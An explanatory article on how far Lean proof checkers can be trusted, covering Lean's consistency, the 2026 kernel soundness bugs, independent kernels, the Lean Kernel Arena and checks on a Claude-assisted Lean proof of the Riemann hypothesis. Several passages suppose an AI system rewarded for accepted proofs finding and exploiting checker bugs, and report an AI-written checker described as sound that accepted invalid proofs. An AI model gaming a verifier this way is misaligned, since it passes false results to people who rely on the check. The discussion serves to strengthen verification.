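For Lean, the extra assumption concerns very large infinite sets. ZFC is the standard list of axioms for set theory. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual ways of building bigger ones, such as collecting all the subsets of a set. If such a cardinal exists, the sets built below it satisfy every axiom of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC therefore can't prove that one exists unless ZFC is inconsistent. Mathematicians who want to use these cardinals have to add an axiom saying they exist, and nobody has found a contradiction in doing so.

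In 2019 Mario Carneiro used inaccessible cardinals to build a model of Lean's logic, which Bresolin and Mamino describe in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. Every type becomes a set, and every expression of that type becomes an element of the set. A proposition becomes the empty set if it is false, and a set with one element if it is true. A proof of "False" would then be an element of the empty set, which has no elements, so Lean's logic is consistent if the set theory used to build the model is consistent. Any one Lean proof needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) accordingly states that Lean is consistent relative to ZFC with $n$ inaccessible cardinals, for every $n$.

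Benjamin Werner had already shown in 1997 that a logic like Lean's can build models of ZFC with any finite number of these cardinals. Together, the two results mean that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is.

Consistency isn't quite enough, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the new axiom creates no contradiction, but the enlarged theory proves something false. They therefore match the two systems more closely, proving that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Someone who accepts those axioms should accept a Lean proof of, say, the twin prime conjecture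 (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2). The result covers much of everyday mathematics, but not statements about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers.

Bresolin and Mamino have a Lean proof of one direction, from set theory to Lean. The direction that matters for trusting Lean uses Carneiro's model, which someone would first have to formalise in another system, such as Isabelle.

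### The kernel bugs of 2026

The known faults are in the code, not the logic. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, throughout its release history. Rocq's kernel had such bugs periodically, which the paper attributes to the kernel's many interacting features.

In 2026 people found bugs in both Rocq and Lean with the help of AI. Rocq's official notes list seven found with Claude's help. Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in one week of July.

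Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the notes for the 22 July release that fixed it. The missing check concerned free variables, which nothing in the surrounding expression introduces. The kernel rejected them in definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. A hostile program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug didn't affect users of comparator, the strict checking tool described earlier.

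The other bug did affect them. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

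The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from an account of the error by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. When the definition of an inductive type used another type that takes parameters, the kernel could skip type-checking an argument if the other type never used the corresponding parameter. De Moura classes this as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

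Someone writing ordinary Lean could not have triggered the bug by accident, because the elaborator checks those arguments before the kernel receives them. Only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel could trigger it. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Carneiro describes the kernel as a backup in case the much larger elaborator has a bug, but in this case the kernel lacked a check that the elaborator had.

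On 28 July, when the false disproof had been public for three days, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. The patched release, described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), has the same date.

Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated bug. It did not verify the name of the type in a projection, an expression that extracts one component from a structured object. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and a fixed version of nanoda was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so only an outdated nanoda accepted the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggests that several bugs surfaced at once because models strong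 enough to find them have recently become available.

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code in the release of 10 August. Five of them fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of those five bugs affected comparator users who relied on the official kernel alone. One of these two was newly listed, a failure to recognise some expressions that can stand for the type of propositions. Later in August, a test version added another check on inductive types, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026).

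As with fuzzing, these counts depend on how hard people search, so they don't show that the kernel has become worse. They do qualify the earlier argument that a proposer's reliability doesn't matter, which assumed that the checker never accepts a false proof. If the checker has a bug, it matters a great deal what the proposer is trying to do. An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger a bug that ordinary Lean code can't reach. But an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might find the bug, and exploiting it would earn the same reward as a real proof.

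### Faults outside the kernel

A kernel checks proof terms, but people write and read text. An independent checker therefore also needs a parser to read exported proofs and a printer to display results. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that neither is part of the kernel. A faulty parser can make a correct kernel check the wrong theorem. The SAT checker drat-trim failed this way when it read $-010$ as $-8$. A faulty printer can show the user a statement that differs from the one the kernel accepted.

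One of the five soundness bugs in the release notes of 10 August was in Lean's module system, which controls what one file can use from another. The bug didn't affect comparator. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute argues that developers should treat some faults outside the kernel as kernel bugs and fix them just as quickly, because users care only whether a false theorem got through, not which component was at fault.

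Independent checkers also usually rely on the same program, lean4export, to write the proofs they read in a shared export format. If it exported the wrong statement, every checker using that file would correctly verify the wrong theorem.

### What a second kernel adds

De Moura proposes using many independent kernels. Suppose each kernel has a 10 per cent chance of containing an unknown soundness bug at any given time. If the bugs arise independently, the chance that two kernels both have one is 1 per cent, and the chance that three all do is 0.1 per cent. Even if every kernel has a bug, a false proof gets through only if it exploits a bug in each one.

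The Collatz "disproof" got past two kernels. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but that users need current versions of both. The point about independent checking is fair, but the Lean developers warn in their notes on the Lean kernel bug that it could be combined with unrelated bugs in other checkers. Anyone who knew about that bug needed only one more in the second kernel, nanoda, and nanoda's bug was already public.

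It is also easy to overestimate how independent two checkers are. Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code, so running both would not have exposed the false proof. Suppose each kernel has a 10 per cent chance of a bug, and 2 of those percentage points come from copied code. The chance that both have a bug is then about 2.7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent. Most of that 2.7 per cent comes from the shared bug, which a single false proof can exploit in both kernels.

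Kernels that share no code can also have bugs at the same time. If people use the same AI models to search every kernel for bugs, they may find bugs in several kernels in the same few weeks, as happened in July. A false proof is then more likely to be checked by two kernels that haven't been fixed yet. Adding kernels also doesn't protect against an inconsistency in the logic, because every faithful kernel implements the same rules.

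Writing another kernel is manageable, even for someone who could not write a whole proof assistant. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that it takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of a dedicated amateur.

### Keeping less in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who developed Isabelle, favours a smaller kernel. He discusses the Collatz episode in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, but says he isn't gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

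Isabelle follows an approach that Robin Milner pioneered in a system called LCF. The programming language the system is written in has a special type for theorems, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. Each function applies one basic rule. Other code can call these functions in any order, so users can write whatever proof tools they like without compromising correctness (Paulson, 2017, *Computational Logic*).

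Inductive types show the difference between the two designs. In Isabelle's main logic, code outside the kernel builds each type from simpler ingredients and proves its properties with the basic rules. A mistake in that code makes the construction fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, and several of the summer's fixes, including the one for the Collatz bug, were in the code that does this.

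A small kernel is slower because the system has to derive many facts that a larger kernel would compute directly. Isabelle also doesn't normally store complete proofs, so a second checker has nothing to recheck unless the user asks Isabelle to record them. Lean stores every proof as a term, which lets programs like nanoda check its theorems and lets users recheck old proofs after somebody repairs the kernel.

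Neither remedy excludes the other. A smaller kernel would also be easier to rewrite independently, and easier to prove correct.

### Checkers with correctness proofs

*Lean4Lean* argues that more testing, the obvious alternative to proving the checker correct, suits frequent, minor bugs better than soundness bugs. Soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in places developers never tested because they hadn't thought of the error. A proof would cover those places too.

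Carneiro's lean4lean is an attempt to prove a checker correct. It is a full checker for Lean, written in Lean so that theorems can be proved about it. The main theorem would be that the program accepts a proof only if the rules of Lean's logic allow it. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the theorem about the checker would show only that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are consistent. Their consistency still depends on the inaccessible cardinals.

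The work has already exposed one soundness bug. According to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the summary of a 2026 talk by Carneiro, large parts of the checker now have correctness proofs, but some theoretical questions about Lean's logic remain open. The unfinished parts matter, as the July bug shows, because Lean4lean contained the faulty code for inductive types, and anyone completing a correct proof about that code would have found the missing check.

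Proving a Lean checker correct in Lean is also somewhat circular, since a bug in Lean's kernel could let through an invalid proof about lean4lean. This is unlikely to happen by accident, and other kernels can check the same proof. Even so, *Lean4Lean* accepts that there are reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean. Rute adds that anyone who relies on a verified checker still trusts everything beneath it, including the compiler and the computer.

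Two newer projects also aim at checkers with correctness proofs: con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs every submitted checker on the same set of files. On 28 November 2026 it had 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. Another 30 corner cases, where either answer is acceptable, don't count towards the scores. A checker may decline a test if it lacks a feature the test needs, and the arena also counts most crashes and timeouts as declined.

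Both sets are necessary because a program that rejected every proof would score 97 out of 97 on the invalid ones, just as a solver that returns no solutions is sound on every equation.

In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Breitner counted five checkers in the arena in February, and by late November there were 36 entries, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. Not all of them are independent, because some are versions of the same program. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an earlier entry that was a modified copy of nanoda. The table shows the results for eight of the 36.

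| Checker | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | Time to check Mathlib (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| official kernel | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 |
| nano-lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 |
| nanoda | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 |
| con-ron | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 9.6 |
| con-leche | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 |
| lean4lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 |
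| vow-lean-kernel | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | not completed |
| nanoclo-fortran | 91 / 6 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | not completed |

(The arena calculates these times from the number of instructions each program runs, so that results from different computers are comparable.)

Eleven of the 36 entries handled every scored test correctly, and nine accepted at least one invalid proof. The repaired official kernel accepts all of Mathlib, so the tested version of the library doesn't depend on the gaps the developers closed in the summer.

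A checker described as sound can still accept invalid proofs. An AI agent, Claude Code, wrote all of vow-lean-kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the program as sound by construction on whatever it accepts, but it accepted two invalid proofs. Like vow-lean-kernel, con-leche and con-ron decline what they can't handle, but they gave no wrong answers.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the invalid proofs were a random sample, 97 correct rejections would allow an error rate of about 3 per cent. But they aren't random, and developers can download most of them and fix their checkers until every test passes. Many tests come from old bugs. In June, two of the 49 invalid proofs then in the arena were ones that nanoda had once accepted. Collecting such cases helps the developers of other kernels, who may have made the same mistake, but it can't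 reveal a mistake that nobody has thought of yet.

The ranking orders checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. The checker lean4cobol rejected 21 valid proofs, yet it ranks above tenet-jvm, which rejected one valid proof and accepted one invalid proof. Once a checker accepts a proof of "False", every theorem it has approved becomes doubtful. A wrong rejection affects only one proof, and the user can try another checker.

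Wrong rejections still make users lose valid proofs, and they lose more when they require several checkers to agree. A user who required both the official kernel and lean4lean to accept a proof would lose 7 of the 150 valid ones, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named "navier-stokes-euler" that the official kernel checks in about 11 minutes. In practice, when two checkers disagree, their developers know where to look for a bug.

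## What did the checks on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis establish?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. Nobody could read the whole proof, so the first assessment of it had to rely on proof checkers.

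The Riemann zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

extended from the complex numbers where it converges to every complex number except 1. The hypothesis is that $\zeta(s) = 0$ only at $-2, -4, -6, \ldots$ and at numbers whose real part is $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and a standard estimate, the integral of $1/\ln t$, gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ is always off by less than $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x/(8\pi)$ for $x \geq 2657$. This bound is about 550 when $x$ is a million. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros and found that all of them have real part $\tfrac{1}{2}$, but there are infinitely many zeros, so this could not prove the hypothesis.

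Alpöge's files also contain a claimed proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like $\zeta(s)$ but with a repeating pattern of coefficients, such as $1 - 1/3^s + 1/5^s - 1/7^s + \cdots$.

### Compilation and axioms

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he compiled all 17,374,215 lines of the release, in 175,187 files, without an error. Lean's elaborator and kernel process every theorem during compilation, so compiling the release could have caught any ordinary mistake, such as a step that doesn't follow or a lemma cited but never proved.

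Dozens of other people also built the library and all obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. A damaged download or a fault in one person's computer is therefore an unlikely explanation for the success.

A successful build doesn't show that Lean checked the proof. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* lists these as separate questions. A project can compile without including the file containing the proof, and it can also compile with a `sorry` in any of its files.

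Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). So neither their proofs nor the results they rely on use `sorry` or assume the hypothesis, or something equally strong, as an extra axiom. The list of axioms can't show whether the five theorems have the right meaning.

### Is it really the Riemann hypothesis?

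Here the checkers had an advantage that most new theorems lack, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced Mathlib's theory of these functions, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. The definition is short:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
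    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if $\zeta(s) = 0$ and $s$ is not a negative even integer or $1$, then the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The statement excludes $s = 1$ because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean has to assign $\zeta(1)$ some value. With that point excluded, the choice of value doesn't matter.

Changing one symbol in the definition would let $n$ be any complex number instead of a natural number. Every $s$ would then equal $-2(n+1)$ for some $n$, so every zero would count as an exception. The altered statement could be proved in a few lines, but that would not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

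People can read the definition above in a minute and confirm that it has no such flaw. They also have to trust the definition of `riemannZeta` that it uses. The rest of Loeffler and Stoll's project gives them some reason to trust it, because it includes a proof of Dirichlet's theorem that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. That proof would have been hard to complete with badly wrong definitions of these functions. Other people had also used the statement. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics gives the Riemann hypothesis in Lean as `RiemannHypothesis`, with `sorry` for the missing proof.

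Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove this exact proposition and not a different one with the same name, according to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か 167年来の超難問、数学史を揺るがす可能性*. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the formal statement were too weak, such a derivation should fail.

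Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that this part of the review would take weeks. It took about a day, mostly because the hard work of writing the statement was done before the proof existed, so the statement could not have been tailored to it.

### Had Lean's own kernel finished?

A replay rechecks the finished proof terms with a kernel, without running the tactics or any other code in the source files. It could have caught a file that tampered with Lean during compilation and added a theorem to Lean's records without a proof.

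News reports differ on whether the official kernel had finished its replay by 22 November. Unwire.hk says that all 175,187 modules (Lean's name for the files of a library) had passed compilation and kernel replay. HeadTopics says the kernel check was still in progress. The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* says more specifically that on 22 November the official kernel was still rechecking the *full export*, a single file containing the whole proof, and that an end-to-end check was also running.

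These accounts are consistent if they describe two different replays. In a replay by module, the kernel checks each file's theorems and assumes that the files it imports are correct. In a replay of the full export, the kernel starts with nothing and works up to the main theorems in one run. The replay by module was probably complete on 22 November, and the replay of the full export probably was not.

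The unfinished run could still have found an inconsistency between modules, such as a file that relied on a different version of a lemma from the one the kernel had checked. But other programs had already checked the full export and accepted it.

| Checker | Material | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| official kernel | modules, separately | accepted |
| official kernel | full export | still running |
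| nanoda | full export | accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| con-leche | full export | accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean | modules, separately | accepted, five of them on a second try |

The difference in speed between nanoda and con-leche is probably due more to how many processors each run used than to the programs, since the two took almost the same time on Mathlib in the Lean Kernel Arena.

### Five modules that hit a limit

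Lean4lean at first failed to accept five of the 175,187 modules because it reached a cap on the number of computation steps. All five passed when Sutherland raised the cap.

A checker that stops at a limit has found no error. Its result is equivalent to "unknown" from an SMT solver, so the first run was incomplete for those five modules, but its soundness was never in question. Reading the five failures as rejections would have meant doubting a valid proof, but counting them as passes would have been worse, because the main theorems may depend on any of those modules. The only correct response was to raise the limit and run the check again.

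(Completeness in the other sense, how many theorems Claude can prove, is a question that one success can't answer. The Claude models in Epoch AI's Erdős test had settled none of its conjectures. Alpöge worked with an internal model from 6 October to 16 November and chose the direction of the research himself.)

### What the independent checkers add

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof and certifying that both the formal statement and the proof are correct (quoted at length in Mint, 2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement. The communities had run the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and checkers written in other programming languages. They had worked from an exported copy that contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the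 source files could interfere with the checks.

The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out. The evidence for the generalised version is Sutherland's log, whose five theorems include the hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. The proof does not settle similar conjectures about many other functions.

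Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that using several kernels helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. That is a little too optimistic, since two kernels accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July. Still, at least five programs, all run after the summer's repairs, would have had to accept a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and no ordinary mistake would cause that.

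According to Mint, the checkers con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs are meant to address worries about Lean's logic, but they do much more to address worries about the checkers' code, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem still limits what can be proved about the logic's consistency. A contradiction in the logic would undermine every theorem in Mathlib, though nobody has a particular reason to suspect one.

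### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, 0.4 per cent of the original length. The joint statement of 21 November doesn't cover this version, because a checker's result applies only to the proof it checked. But anyone can run the same tests on the new proof, again comparing the proposition it proves with Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`.

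If the original proof is sound, a second one isn't needed to establish the hypothesis. A second proof would help if someone found a fault in the first that the second didn't share, but its greater benefit is that people can read it much faster. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would take about 24 years of working days to read the original and just over five weeks to read the short version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline of the short proof and a longer guide to the original.

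### Do people understand it?

No one yet fully understands the proof, including Alpöge. He wrote in his note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics. He warned in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude worked out, which he based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", and he referred readers with doubts to the Lean code.

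The proof starts from a familiar argument, which Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. His argument uses derivatives, which have no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced them with a long chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The full proof contains dozens of arguments on this scale. Terence Tao's preliminary impression was that the proof draws on the full strength of modern work in several branches of number theory.

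Nobody has published a complete prose version of the proof. Many reports gave its length as 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said the number was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. He also admitted that the Lean code contains a lot of rubbish, though it compiles. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000.

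Mathematicians who regard the question as settled have a strong case. Hundreds of papers prove theorems that assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The theorems that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. Speaking to Scientific American, Hector Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, compared a proof that is both correct *and understood* to a Rosetta Stone connecting branches of mathematics.

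Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers shows what a bare "true" is worth. The test tries one base after another, and a suitable base exposes $n$ as composite. Anyone can repeat that step, so the answer "composite" was always reliable. The answer "prime" was not, because a base that nobody had tried might still expose the number. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, every odd composite $n$ has a revealing base of at most $2(\ln n)^2$. For a number of 100 digits, that means trying at most about 106,000 bases. With the hypothesis proved, Miller's test is a decision procedure. (Since 2002 there has been another fast one that never needed the hypothesis.)

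Others want more than confirmation that the proof is correct. Saha distinguishes between knowing that a proof exists and understanding it, because understanding lets mathematicians extend the result and form new conjectures. According to IBTimes Australia, James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, was "super excited" by the news but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had produced the proof. Eugenia Cheng denies that this is mathematics at all. In a passage quoted by The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering.

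None of these objections is that the proof contains an error. Maynard seems to accept that the hypothesis is true but to be dissatisfied with how he knows it. The checks establish its truth about as well as any checks could, but a kernel's acceptance doesn't explain why the zeros lie where they do.

### The million-dollar prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute can consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved.

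The wait gives readers time to find mistakes in a prose proof, and such mistakes account for most failed solutions of famous problems. It is less necessary when a checker has already verified every line, but passing a checker does not make a proof published or generally accepted. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the proof an announcement of historic significance and said that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". As of early December, the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, the institute will consider the award once formal verification is complete.

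### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

Another Millennium Prize Problem had its own AI announcement two months earlier. On 8 September OpenAI claimed to have settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for a flowing fluid:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an outside force. The claim is that a flow can start smoothly and still reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's result is for the version with an outside force, which the Clay Institute's official description of the problem allows if the force is smooth and fades at large distances.

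These conditions on $f$ make the formal statement harder to get right than that of the Riemann hypothesis. Without them, one could easily solve the problem by picking any suitable velocity that becomes infinite after one second and defining $f$ as whatever makes the two sides of the equation equal. The force would normally become infinite too, so this wouldn't show how fluids behave on their own. If a Lean statement omitted the requirement that $f$ stay smooth, the kernel would accept this trick as a proof.

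Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI formalised its result in Lean. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results he had obtained with Alpöge. Three of them had Lean proofs, and he held back a fourth because its Lean check hadn't finished. Computational Complexity describes this as a new use of Lean, time-stamping a theorem so that mathematicians can claim it before writing it up.

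Readers of that post asked how far a Lean certificate can be trusted by itself. One answered that bugs in Lean seem to matter only for proofs built to exploit them, and that an error in coding the problem statement is more likely. Another replied that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well find and exploit a bug. The Riemann proof was therefore compared with a trusted statement, to address errors in the problem statement, and run through independent checkers, to address bugs in Lean.

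UA.News reports that, as of early December, the Navier–Stokes result had not been confirmed with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. Both proofs exist in Lean, so the use of Lean doesn't explain the difference. For the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders had a one-sentence definition that predated the proof, and within two days they had checked the proof with several programs and published the results.
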